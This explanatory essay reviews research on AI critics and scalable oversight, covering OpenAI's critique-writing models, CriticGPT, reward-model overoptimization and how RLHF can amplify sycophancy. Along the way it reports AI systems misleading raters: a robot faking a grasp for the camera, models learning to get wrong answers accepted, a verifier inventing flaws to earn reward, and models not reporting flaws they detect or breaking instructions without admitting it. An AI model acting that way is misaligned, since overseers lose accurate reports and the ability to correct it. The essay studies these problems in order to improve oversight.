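# AI critics and legibility training: do they show that AI can help people evaluate superhuman AI?

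## Why people who rate AI output may need AI help

AI critics are language models that point out flaws in AI output to help a person judge it. Legibility training teaches a model to write solutions that are easier to check. OpenAI published three experiments on these methods between 2022 and 2024. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise short summaries and gave the critiques to people looking for flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic, CriticGPT, to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model to write solutions to school maths problems that a weaker model could check, then tested whether people also found the solutions easier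 to check.

All three teams were ultimately concerned with how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot judge unaided. Success on summaries, code and school maths does not establish that their methods would work for such systems. The problem starts with a training method that depends heavily on human judgment.

### From raters' choices to a trained model

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed it on video games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train systems on tasks, such as a backflip by a simulated robot, where a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it or write a formula for it.

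In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, a language model, with the help of 40 contractors. People in this role are also called labelers, trainers or raters. The work had three steps.

1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
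2. Raters compared several answers to the same prompt and ranked them, for about 33,000 prompts. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices.
3. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. No rater took part.

The reward model gives each answer a number, r. Fitting it means finding numbers whose differences match the raters' choices, usually under this rule:

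P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Raters should split evenly between two answers with equal scores. They should prefer an answer that scores one point higher 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher 88% of the time. This saves a lot of labour, since the reward model can score any number of answers that no person ever reads. But it also means the language model is tuned to a prediction of human approval.

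### What becomes of the raters' mistakes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time judges it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. The score can fail to reflect whether the answer is correct because the reward model mispredicts the rater's judgment or because the rater misjudges the answer.

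Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage from optimising against a reward model that predicts its raters imperfectly. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the humans and trained smaller ones to predict its scores. As they optimised against a small model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. When they drew many answers and kept the one the small model scored highest, the large model's score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selection has moved from the original model's behaviour. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, after which more optimisation makes the answers worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes the same rise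 and fall in methods that don't use a separate reward model.

More data and larger reward models soften this effect, but they don't correct the raters' own errors, because a perfect predictor of raters would predict their mistakes too. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming in the fitting that raters answer at random 10% of the time. But when most raters make a mistake in the same direction, the reward model learns it as a preference. The usual quality control looks for raters who disagree with their colleagues, so it won't reliably find these shared mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who share working conditions may share a bias and therefore agree with one another.

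Optimisation then amplifies the shared mistake. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this effect in sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), up to a constant, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation. Suppose that raters pick the agreeable answer over the corrective one 60% of the time. By the rule above, the reward model scores agreement about 0.4 points higher. A model that initially agreed in 30% of its answers will then agree in 39% at β = 1, 76% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10.

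In the earliest cases, raters' mistakes were easy to spot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but only appeared to, by placing its hand between the object and the camera. The raters, who judged from video, approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. The later work takes the same approach of helping people evaluate what they are shown while leaving the training method unchanged.

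Evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches language models to fool raters is more contested. Wen and colleagues gave people up to three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question and up to ten to judge each program, using outputs from models before and after RLHF. RLHF barely made the models more accurate, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading and 18 on programming. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the reward model in the reading task was never given the story, and that the language model was given so little of it that some 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they reran one setting with the full story, a newer model and other fixes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the sign of cheating disappeared, but they did not repeat the tests with people.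 They accept that the incentive to mislead is real, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strongly it affects normal training. That seems right, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

A deployed product gives a plainer example, though the raters were users rather than people hired to rate. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signal probably contributed. Users who tried the updated model before its release had seemed to like it.

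According to the same account, ratings are now one training signal among several. When a program can run tests or a proof checker can check a proof, nobody needs to rely on a rater's judgment. The difficulty is with work that has no such check, or whose check covers only part of what people care about.

### Help with judging

Research on this difficulty is called scalable oversight. Saunders and colleagues ask how people can give useful feedback on tasks that are difficult for them to evaluate. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, want supervision that stays reliable even after models have overtaken people at most of the skills a task requires, which is a stricter standard, so a method could meet the Saunders definition and still fail this one.

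If AI helps people rate AI output, someone must also judge the AI assistant. The assistant can still help if checking work is easier than producing it, which all three OpenAI experiments assume. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this as an assumption about "many tasks" and supports it with an analogy from computer science. With known methods, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

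Leike and colleagues used this premise to build a larger scheme called recursive reward modeling. People first train an assistant on a task simple enough for them to judge alone. That assistant helps them judge a harder task, so that they can train a second system on it, and the second system helps them with an even harder task. To train a model that writes novels, for instance, people would use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, each also trained by RLHF. A critic is an assistant of this kind, and Saunders and colleagues suggest critics of critics as a further step. People do a smaller share of the work at each level. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors at one level grow into large ones at the next.

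A bug from the CriticGPT paper is an especially convincing example of why raters may need AI help. A user asks for a Python function that makes a list of n empty lists. A contractor alters the correct code so that it creates one empty list and repeats it n times. The printed result looks the same, but all n entries are now a single list, so a change to one appears in all of them. A reviewer who doesn't know this Python quirk can study the line for a long time and see nothing wrong. Once a critic has reported the problem, the same reviewer can check it within a minute by putting a number into the first list and printing the others.

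Legibility training relies on a related version of the premise, that a reader can follow a clear solution without being able to find it. Neither version holds in every case. Leike and colleagues make an exception for yes-or-no questions when the answer comes without an explanation. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. To evaluate it, people must answer complex economic questions, which in turn require predictions about the climate.

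In the bug example, the reviewer's one-minute test shows that a bug exists, but no comparable test shows that the rest of the code is sound. A critic that reports no bugs may have missed some.

A critic therefore needs two scores. Suppose a program contains ten bugs, and a critic reports eight problems, six of which are real. Its recall, the share of the real bugs that it reported, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Its precision, the share of its reports that were real, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. The other two reports are false alarms. If the critic instead reported twenty problems and caught nine of the ten bugs, its recall would rise to 90% and its precision would fall to 45%. McAleese and colleagues found this trade-off in practice. Longer critiques tended to cover more of the real problems but also to contain more invented ones. A false alarm wastes the rater's time if the rater recognizes it, and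 adds a new error to the ratings if not. Computing recall also requires knowing how many bugs there are, a problem researchers can get around by planting bugs themselves.

### Three claims about what AI help can do

The most modest claim is that AI helps raters find more flaws in work they can already judge. People overlook things when they are tired or hurried, and a list of possible flaws makes them more thorough. Testing this is fairly simple, because a careful person with enough time can supply the ground truth (the correct verdict) for scoring other raters. Saunders and colleagues put their own task in this category. Their raters understood the summaries well and needed about ten minutes to judge one.

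A stronger claim is that AI helps people judge work that they lack the knowledge or skill to judge well. Bowman and colleagues describe a test of this claim called "sandwiching", which they take from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than the participants but less than the experts. The participants work with the model and without the experts, who only mark the results at the end. In a simplified trial, with answer keys in place of experts, participants could chat with an unreliable AI assistant while they answered exam questions or questions about a long story. They beat the assistant by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The trial had only five people per task, and the researchers left out one person from each group who had done too well alone to count as a non-expert. The story questions also make the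 two claims hard to separate, because any fluent reader can answer them in half an hour and a five-minute limit made them hard.

The subject is important because of the claim that AI will help people evaluate superhuman output, meaning work whose quality even experts cannot reliably judge unaided. McAleese and colleagues expected models to produce such work soon. Sandwiching cannot test the claim directly, because it needs someone at the end who knows the right answer, and by definition no unaided expert does. Bowman and colleagues hope that if a technique keeps succeeding without the experts' help, people will trust it enough to use it when no expert can check the result. This extrapolation depends on the premise about checking, because a reported flaw in superhuman work would have to be as easy to confirm as the report about the repeated list, even when the reader cannot understand the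 work around it.

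## The 2022 models that criticised summaries, and what they did for raters

The earliest of OpenAI's three experiments dates from June 2022 and tested whether AI critiques help people find flaws in work they can already judge. Saunders and colleagues used a reading task they call topic-based summarisation. Each question is about one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story or the duties of a ministry, and the answer is a summary of up to a paragraph. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about some 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They chose questions that a keyword search would not answer, and usually added one on a topic the text did not cover, for which the right answer is blank. The models were no more capable than people at this task, according to OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

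### One model for writing, judging and criticising

The team trained a single language model on several tasks at once. Given a text and a question about it, the model learned to:

- write a summary;
- judge whether a summary has any flaw, yes or no;
- write a critique that points out one flaw;
- judge whether a critique is valid and helpful, yes or no;
- rewrite a summary, either in response to a critique or simply to improve it.

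In the paper's main example, the narrator of a short story describes a quiet king who does every job himself instead of giving orders, and finally thanks "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The task is to summarise the story's setting. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and adds that the king is good and active and that the narrator is a child. The summary is judged to have a flaw, and the critique, which is judged helpful, is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The rewritten summary places the kingdom in the video game Minecraft but keeps everything else, including the remarks about the king's character, which have little to do with the setting. A rater who skims the story could easily miss the mention of Minecraft, but would know to look for it after reading the critique.

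Contractors did each of these tasks themselves, and the team trained the model to predict what they had written, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Most of the tasks need an existing summary or critique to work on, so the team collected the data in three rounds. First, contractors wrote questions and summaries, and a model learned to summarise from them. Next, contractors judged, criticised and rewrote that model's summaries. A model trained on the enlarged data then wrote critiques, and in the last round contractors judged between 8 and 16 of these for each summary. The final training data for topic-based summaries included about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of critiques.

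For the yes-or-no tasks, the team computed a score from the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers:

helpfulness score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the critique scores 0.75. A filter like this is necessary because the model writes a critique when asked, even if the summary is perfect. A low score means the critique is probably a false alarm.

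### What raters did with eight critiques

To measure the effect on raters, the team used texts of very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, longer than the training texts, in the hope that this would make the effect of assistance larger. Each question came with three summaries. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Six raters who had not seen the text before judged one summary each. Two raters judged each summary, one with the model's critiques and one without.

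All the raters wrote as many different critiques as they could think of, graded each one from minor to critical, and rated the summary from 1 to 7. They had no time limit. The team asked them to read only as much of the text as they needed, but to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. Raters in the assisted group also saw eight critiques from the model, minus duplicates, sorted by helpfulness score, with the scores shown. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it.

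The model wrote its eight critiques with different amounts of randomness to vary them, but they could still overlap heavily. The team published a random sample of critiques from a related test, including eight about a summary of Noël Oakeshott's family life. The summary mentions that she had four children, and five of the eight critiques amount to requests for the children's names.

Raters listed about 50% more critiques with assistance, and the number rose for all three kinds of summary. Assisted raters copied about as many critiques from the model as unassisted raters wrote in total, and they edited only 15% of the ones they copied. So they wrote roughly half as many critiques of their own as they would have without help. The model's critiques may have already covered the flaws they would have found, or the raters may have searched less once they had a list. The published results do not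 distinguish between these explanations.

Assistance hardly changed how long raters took, except that each additional critique added about a minute. In an earlier trial, raters without help found 0.74 critiques per summary in 6.3 minutes. With four model critiques they found 1.06 in 5.8 minutes, and with eight they found 1.31 in 6.3 minutes.

The results for model-written summaries matter most for RLHF, because RLHF raters judge a model's answers. Unassisted raters found something to criticise in 54% of these summaries, and assisted raters in 78%. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 with assistance.

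Most of the additional critiques were minor, and most were about coverage, meaning that the summary had left out something relevant. Raters also reported more major and critical flaws and more inaccuracies, but these increases were smaller. Complaints about coverage are hard to settle because every summary leaves things out. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, an assessment on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, shares its title with OpenAI's announcement and was written by someone who had previously worked with the team. It includes a randomly chosen summary about the 1997 Singer Akai Cup that names the host city and the three national teams. The model criticised the summary for not mentioning the winners, and the rewritten version adds that Sri Lanka won. The assessment's author could see how this would help a person but found it unclear how to trade length against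 detail. A rater who acts on every critique of this kind will tend to reward longer summaries, whether or not readers want them.

The critic was also a worse reviewer than the people it assisted. In a separate test, raters found its critiques helpful more often than those of a general-purpose model trained with RLHF, but substantially less often than critiques written by people. A weaker reviewer can still help a stronger one if it finds some flaws the stronger one misses.

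### Flaws planted on purpose

None of these figures shows that the additional critiques were correct. A rater who sees eight suggestions may accept some bad ones, and without an answer key nobody can tell a misleading critique of a good summary from a valid critique of a poor one. The deliberately misleading summaries are the strongest test in the paper because their writers knew what was wrong with them. The team asked for severe flaws that would take a reader a long time to find, and each writer recorded the intended critique, usually one per summary. Afterwards the writers checked whether the raters had found the flaw and judged whether each of the raters' critiques was valid.

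One of these summaries describes the duties of two government bodies in Azerbaijan. In the honest version, the Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences by the police and by its own staff. The misleading version replaces the police with judges. The unassisted rater complained only that the summary had left out some duties. The assisted rater copied a model-written critique that the ministry is not responsible for preventing offences by judges and ministry staff. This critique identifies the planted flaw, but it may be wrong about ministry staff, since the honest summary includes that duty.

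Some planted flaws were obvious. One author entered "No answer" for a question about asynchronous programming, although the text clearly discusses it. Another changed a story about a girl called Yafa so that soldiers took away her mother instead of her father. Both raters caught this error. The assisted rater marked it as critical but still gave the summary 7 out of 7, presumably by accident.

| Results for misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
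|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws that raters found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid critiques that the author had not anticipated, per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |
| Share of critiques that the author judged valid | 73% | 71% |

The margins are one standard error. If we treat the two detection rates as independent, the gap of 18 percentage points has a standard error of about 7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Assisted raters found two thirds more planted flaws than unassisted raters did, although the paper's summary gives the increase as 50%. Assisted raters still missed more than half of the flaws, while unassisted raters missed almost three quarters, despite having unlimited time and instructions to be thorough.

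The share of valid critiques was nearly the same in both groups, which suggests that assistance did not make raters much less careful about what they accepted. But assisted raters wrote more critiques, so they also made more invalid ones. The figures imply about 0.39 invalid critiques per summary with assistance, against 0.23 without. These numbers are less reliable than the detection rates because validity depended on the opinion of the summary's writer. The small rise in critiques that the writer had not anticipated is within the margin of error. The clear improvement was therefore in finding planted flaws, and a model's natural errors may be easier or harder to notice than errors a person has invented. The Alignment Forum assessment also describes the misleading summaries as the cleanest test. Its author expected critiques to help with natural errors too, but thought this would be much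 harder to measure.

### Longer lists of flaws and better ratings

In ordinary RLHF, raters choose between answers instead of listing flaws, and Saunders and colleagues started with that task. They gave raters critiques while they compared summaries, and used the combined judgment of five unassisted people as a stand-in for the correct choice. Critiques written by people made raters significantly more accurate, but the improvements from model-written critiques were small and within the noise. Assistance did make comparisons faster. The team stopped because a clear result would have required much more labour, and switched to listing flaws, where they expected an effect to be easiest to measure.

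Finding more flaws should help a rater choose the better of two summaries, but a rater could also mark down the better one after finding several more trivial flaws in it. The team also didn't train a new summariser on the judgments of assisted raters to see whether it improved, which they propose as a next step.

### Models that criticise and revise their own work

Assistance on model-written summaries requires a model to find flaws in its own output. The team again assumed that checking work is easier than producing it, so a model might notice mistakes it had failed to avoid. They compared five models of different capability by asking raters to judge how often each model's critiques of its own summaries were helpful.

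More capable models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. Raters found no flaw in over 30% of the best models' summaries, and in under 15% of the weakest models'. But the better models also criticised their own summaries more successfully, and this ability improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise. The pattern held when the team counted only summaries in which a person had found a flaw, so it wasn't just a result of raters overlooking flaws in good writing.

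If this trend continued, critics would keep up with the models they criticise, as supervising stronger systems would require. The evidence that it would continue is thin. Results were similar but less consistent on four artificial tasks where a program could check every critique, including adding six-digit numbers and putting words in alphabetical order. The researchers write that they have no strong reason to consider the trend fundamental, and that it might disappear if reinforcement learning trained both the answers and the critiques.

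The team also tested whether critiques helped a model revise its own summaries. Small models gained little or nothing from revision. Large models improved their summaries, and improved them more with a critique if they first wrote several critiques and picked the one with the highest helpfulness score. According to the Alignment Forum assessment, the revised summaries beat the originals about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. Its author found this gain suggestive but too small to rule out other explanations. In a strong rival method that used no critiques, the model wrote several revisions directly and kept the one in which it predicted the fewest problems. This possibly worked better for a similar amount of computation.

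### An easy task and an imitative critic

The main limitation, which Saunders and colleagues acknowledge, is that raters need little help with an easy ten-minute task, so a positive result might not carry over to harder work. A critic could help raters notice what they had overlooked, but the experiment did not test whether it could help them judge work they lacked the knowledge to evaluate.

The lack of ground truth is a problem for every result except those on the planted flaws. The paper acknowledges that raters may have trusted the model too much or made mistakes, and that some of the critiques they accepted were nit-picking. The case for critics also assumes that people can judge a critique more easily than the work it criticises. If that were strongly true of summaries, one might expect raters to agree more often about critiques than about summaries, but the paper reports that they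 agreed about 75% of the time when ranking either. Rankings depend partly on taste, so this result doesn't refute the assumption, but it doesn't support it either.

The critic was also limited by its training. It learned to imitate critiques from the same pool of contractors who later used it, and the authors think it unlikely to produce a criticism that none of them would have written. In effect, the critic used the contractors' past work to remind them to be more careful.

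The 2022 paper describes how a critic might go further. Suppose software often contains a security weakness that nobody has discovered. Raters would never mark code down for it, so a model trained on their verdicts would not learn to avoid it. But if a critic pointed the weakness out, a programmer might be able to confirm it. Finding such a weakness probably takes more than imitating human critiques. McAleese and colleagues later trained CriticGPT with RLHF, which can reward a critique that people recognise as good even if they wouldn't have thought of it.

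The Alignment Forum assessment called the 2022 work probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output in a realistic setting, and a promising sign, but not yet a convincing demonstration that the approach would work for alignment in practice. That is a fair reading of the results. The results with planted flaws are good evidence that a mediocre critic can direct a competent reader to something the reader would have missed, but weak evidence about readers who could not have understood the flaw by themselves. A critic can also direct people only to the flaws it states, and the team found signs that their models could detect some flaws without stating them.

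## Whether a model states the flaws it can detect

Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models detected flaws without stating them. They measured how well a model could pick the better of its own answers, and compared this with how well its critiques could support the same choice. The same model judged and criticised the answers, so a gap between the two results should not be due to a difference in knowledge between critic and judge.

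### Three scores for one model

The comparison uses three scores, named after the generator, the discriminator and the critique.

- **G** is the average quality of a single answer.
- **D** is the quality of the answer that the model's own judgment picks out of two. The model writes two answers to the same question and estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the one with the lower estimate.
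- **C** is the quality of the answer that critiques pick out of two. The model criticises both answers, a person checks whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less severe flaw. An invalid critique counts as no flaw.

Both answers respond to the same question because a discriminator could otherwise do well just by detecting which questions are hard. The team's measures of quality included ratings from 1 to 7, the share of answers without a flaw, and how often people prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary answer from the same model (the win rate).

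G is always 50% on this last measure, since an ordinary answer beats another ordinary answer half the time. Even a perfect chooser can't reach 100%, because the ordinary answer is itself one of the candidates. With two candidates, the chooser picks that very answer half the time, which counts as half a win. The other half of the time it picks the better answer and wins outright:

½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾

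With N candidates, the chosen answer and the ordinary one are the same 1/N of the time, and each such tie counts as half a win. The highest possible win rate is therefore 1 − 1/(2N), or 75% for two candidates and about 94% for eight. This narrow range makes differences look small. If a model's judgment finds the better of two answers 80% of the time and its critiques find it 70% of the time, D is only 65% and C is 60%.

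When D is higher than G, the model can partly detect which of its answers are poor. When C is higher than G, people can improve the model's output by checking its critiques. The difference between D and C matters most for scalable oversight. If D is higher, the model detects some bad answers without giving a reason a person can confirm. People have a similar limitation. Saunders and colleagues point out that anyone can tell a cat from a dog in a photo, but may struggle to explain why a particular cat isn't a dog.

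If a model often makes a mistake that it can detect but never mentions in its critiques, raters who depend on those critiques will approve the mistake, and training will reinforce it. The model's verdicts are a poor substitute for critiques, because people can't check an unexplained verdict on work they can't evaluate themselves.

### What the comparison found

D and C were both consistently higher than G, except where a model could not do the task at all. Whether D was higher than C depended on the task. Besides summaries, the team again used artificial tasks that a program could check. In 3-SAT, the model must choose true or false for each of several variables so that every condition in a list holds. RACE consists of multiple-choice questions about a text.

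| Task | What a valid critique states | D compared with C |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | A flaw that a person accepts | Higher |
| 3-SAT | A condition that the answer breaks | Higher |
| Addition | A wrong digit and its correct value | Lower |
| RACE | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer | Lower |

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of summaries, but the difference between D and C stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. On most of the artificial tasks, the difference may have shrunk as models got larger, but on RACE it increased. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the differences depend on the task, and that it isn't clear whether training can eliminate the difference between D and C in general.

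The negative results arise because C benefits from the checking program and D does not. Suppose a model is unsure about a sum and guesses that the third digit should be 4. If the program confirms the guess, the researchers know that the answer is wrong, even though the model was only guessing. The team suspected that C would fall below D on these tasks if the model had to rate its own critiques, but did not test this.

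People also checked the critiques of summaries, so C had the same advantage there, but it was still lower than D. Showing people eight critiques of each answer instead of one raised C, but it still seemed to fall short of D.

### Good guesses or unstated knowledge

A discriminator can be right without having found a flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a contractor's writing style and have learned that this contractor's summaries tend to be poor, which would help it choose but give it no specific flaw to report. The human verdicts are also unreliable as ground truth, since raters missed many flaws in the assistance experiment. If raters tend to favour a certain style, a discriminator trained on their verdicts can learn to favour it too, and D will rise for reasons unrelated to flaws.

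The critic may also have used its attempts on trivial flaws. In one randomly chosen sample, a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights misspells "principles" as "principals". Five critiques remained after duplicates were removed, and all five were about this word, so they don't help a reader judge whether the summary describes Pompeo's views correctly. The model gave the best of them a helpfulness score of 0.73.

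One useful test paired honest summaries with deliberately misleading ones. The model's direct judgment identified the misleading summary more reliably than the helpfulness scores of its critiques did, however many critiques it wrote. But this result is hard to interpret because helpfulness scores don't measure severity, so a valid complaint about spelling can score higher than a critique that points out a planted error.

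The 3-SAT result has fewer alternative explanations, because no contractor's style is involved and a program decides which answers are correct. The models were better at picking the right answer than at naming a condition that the wrong one violated. They may still have relied on statistical patterns in the answers, but this is the paper's clearest evidence that a model can judge answers better than it can explain what is wrong with them.

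The more worrying interpretation is that models have information about flaws that their critiques leave out. OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, takes this view, stating that models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". Saunders and colleagues connect this to a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an AI system guarding a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose footage looks good. One plan is to tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe after a thief has taken it. To predict this footage correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering, but people can't see it in the footage.

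One remedy is to train the system to answer questions, using cases simple enough for people to know the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two things it could learn to do: report what it has worked out about the diamond, or predict what a person watching the footage would believe. Both give the same answers throughout training and differ only when the footage fools people. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, the training even favours predicting their beliefs.

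A critic that imitates contractors' critiques is in a similar position, since its training rewards what a contractor would have written. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't address flaws a model can't put into words, and that the difference between D and C could stay large despite much effort. But their measurements on summaries don't show that models were hiding flaws beyond human understanding. People decided which summaries were better, so D could rise only when the model's choice matched theirs.

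### Critics since 2022

Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on current models. Many later tests of critics can't replace it, because they don't score the critique separately from the verdict. *RealCritic* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, for rating a critique as good whenever it correctly states whether a solution is right, even if its explanation is worthless.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, using GPT-5.4 as the reference. Across eight models, the share of answers GPT-5.4 judged correct ranged from 16% to 99%, but the share of critiques whose verdicts it agreed with ranged only from 88% to 96%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had the lowest share of correct answers, reached 95% on critiques. This supports the idea that criticising is easier than answering, but it provides little evidence about unstated flaws, because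 the agreement rate doesn't measure what the critiques omitted.

Training can reward a model for a correct verdict even when its reasons are wrong. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a mathematical proof and then score it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the score part of its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is an expert's. If the expert gave a flawed proof 0.5, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving the same score and inventing a flaw.

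The team therefore trained another model to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The ratings may overstate the improvement, because the model that gave them also helped determine the reward. But the result fits the 2022 finding that a model's judgment is a poor guide to the quality of its explanations.

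When Shao and colleagues asked the model that wrote the proofs to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They then made accurate self-assessment part of its reward, with a weight of 0.24 against 0.76 for the proof itself. After this training, the model usually identified the real problems in proofs that it could not complete. This suggests that, at least in mathematics, training can make a model report flaws in its own work that it had not reported before.

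Similar problems arise in tasks judged by people's preferences instead of proofs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, asked 19 models to choose between two answers and give five reasons, then counted how many of the human experts' reasons each model gave. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer the experts preferred. o3's reasons included that the other answer was too long and left out the product's name. o3-mini credited the better answer for describing itself as "Under 100 Characters", and gave none of the experts' four reasons.

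Even the best models found only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Their other reasons weren't necessarily wrong, since a model can notice something valid that the experts didn't list. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for choosing correctly, its share of matching reasons fell from 25% to 21%, and it shifted from specific evidence towards vague remarks such as "the code has a logical error". Rewarding the reasons as well raised the share to 37%. Training a model only to choose correctly can therefore improve its judgment while making its reasons harder to check.

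Rewarding only useful feedback has the opposite weakness. In *Critique-RL* (2025), Xi, Huang and colleagues trained critics on school maths problems by rewarding them when another model's revised answer was correct. Depending on the exact reward, the critics either left too many wrong answers alone or led the other model to change right ones. They became better at recognising right answers or wrong answers, but not both. Xi and colleagues got better results by first training the critic to judge correctly, then adding the reward for useful feedback while still rewarding correct judgments. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) reports the same pattern for critics of AI-built websites. But the weakness isn't universal. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critic trained on programming also judged a stronger model's answers about as well as Claude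 3.5 Sonnet did.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence of unreported flaws. The researchers gave models answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. The models saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, and had to say that the cited one was out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such errors. When the researchers added an incomplete official record that listed the old standard as still in force, Gemini caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. The models passed most of the missed errors without comment.

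Gemini left some flaws unstated because of the form it had to fill in. Once the form let models report a conflict between the record and the evidence, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, though the other models rarely or never did. Shah and colleagues cannot say why the models followed the record. The models may have noticed the conflict and left it out, or the record may have changed their judgment, in which case they saw no flaw to report.

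OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes an attempt to train disclosure directly. The model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards this report only for honesty, so the model loses no reward by admitting a violation. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it 4.4% of the time on average. This figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. The method also concerns broken instructions, which a model can probably describe more easily than a weakness it registers only as a low score.

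## How CriticGPT was trained to find bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with RLHF instead of having it imitate contractors' critiques, so raters had to judge which of its critiques were right. This is difficult with code, because a rater who can't find the bugs in a program may not be able to tell a real bug from a plausible false alarm. The team therefore paid contractors to insert bugs before anyone compared critiques, so that each rater knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

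CriticGPT started from the same saved copy of a GPT-4 model as the versions of ChatGPT in the experiment. It reads a user's request and ChatGPT's answer, then writes a critique that quotes passages of the code, called highlights, and comments on each.

### From an inserted bug to a trained critic

The requests and answers came from OpenAI's training data for ChatGPT. The team kept answers in which at least half of the lines were Python. The paper illustrates the contractor's work with the function that makes a list of n lists.

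1. The contractor changes ChatGPT's code so that all n entries are the same list.
2. The contractor writes a comment about the bug, as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. An existing critic reviews the altered code three times. If it reports the bug every time, the contractor should try a trickier one.
4. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth is the contractor's own comment. One of the critiques in the illustration complains that the function's name isn't descriptive.

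The contractor rates each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it reports the inserted bug, whether it misses any serious problem, whether it contains a nitpick or a false alarm, and how concise it is. The contractor also rates its overall quality relative to the other three. Contractors tended to overrate their own comments but occasionally preferred a model's critique.

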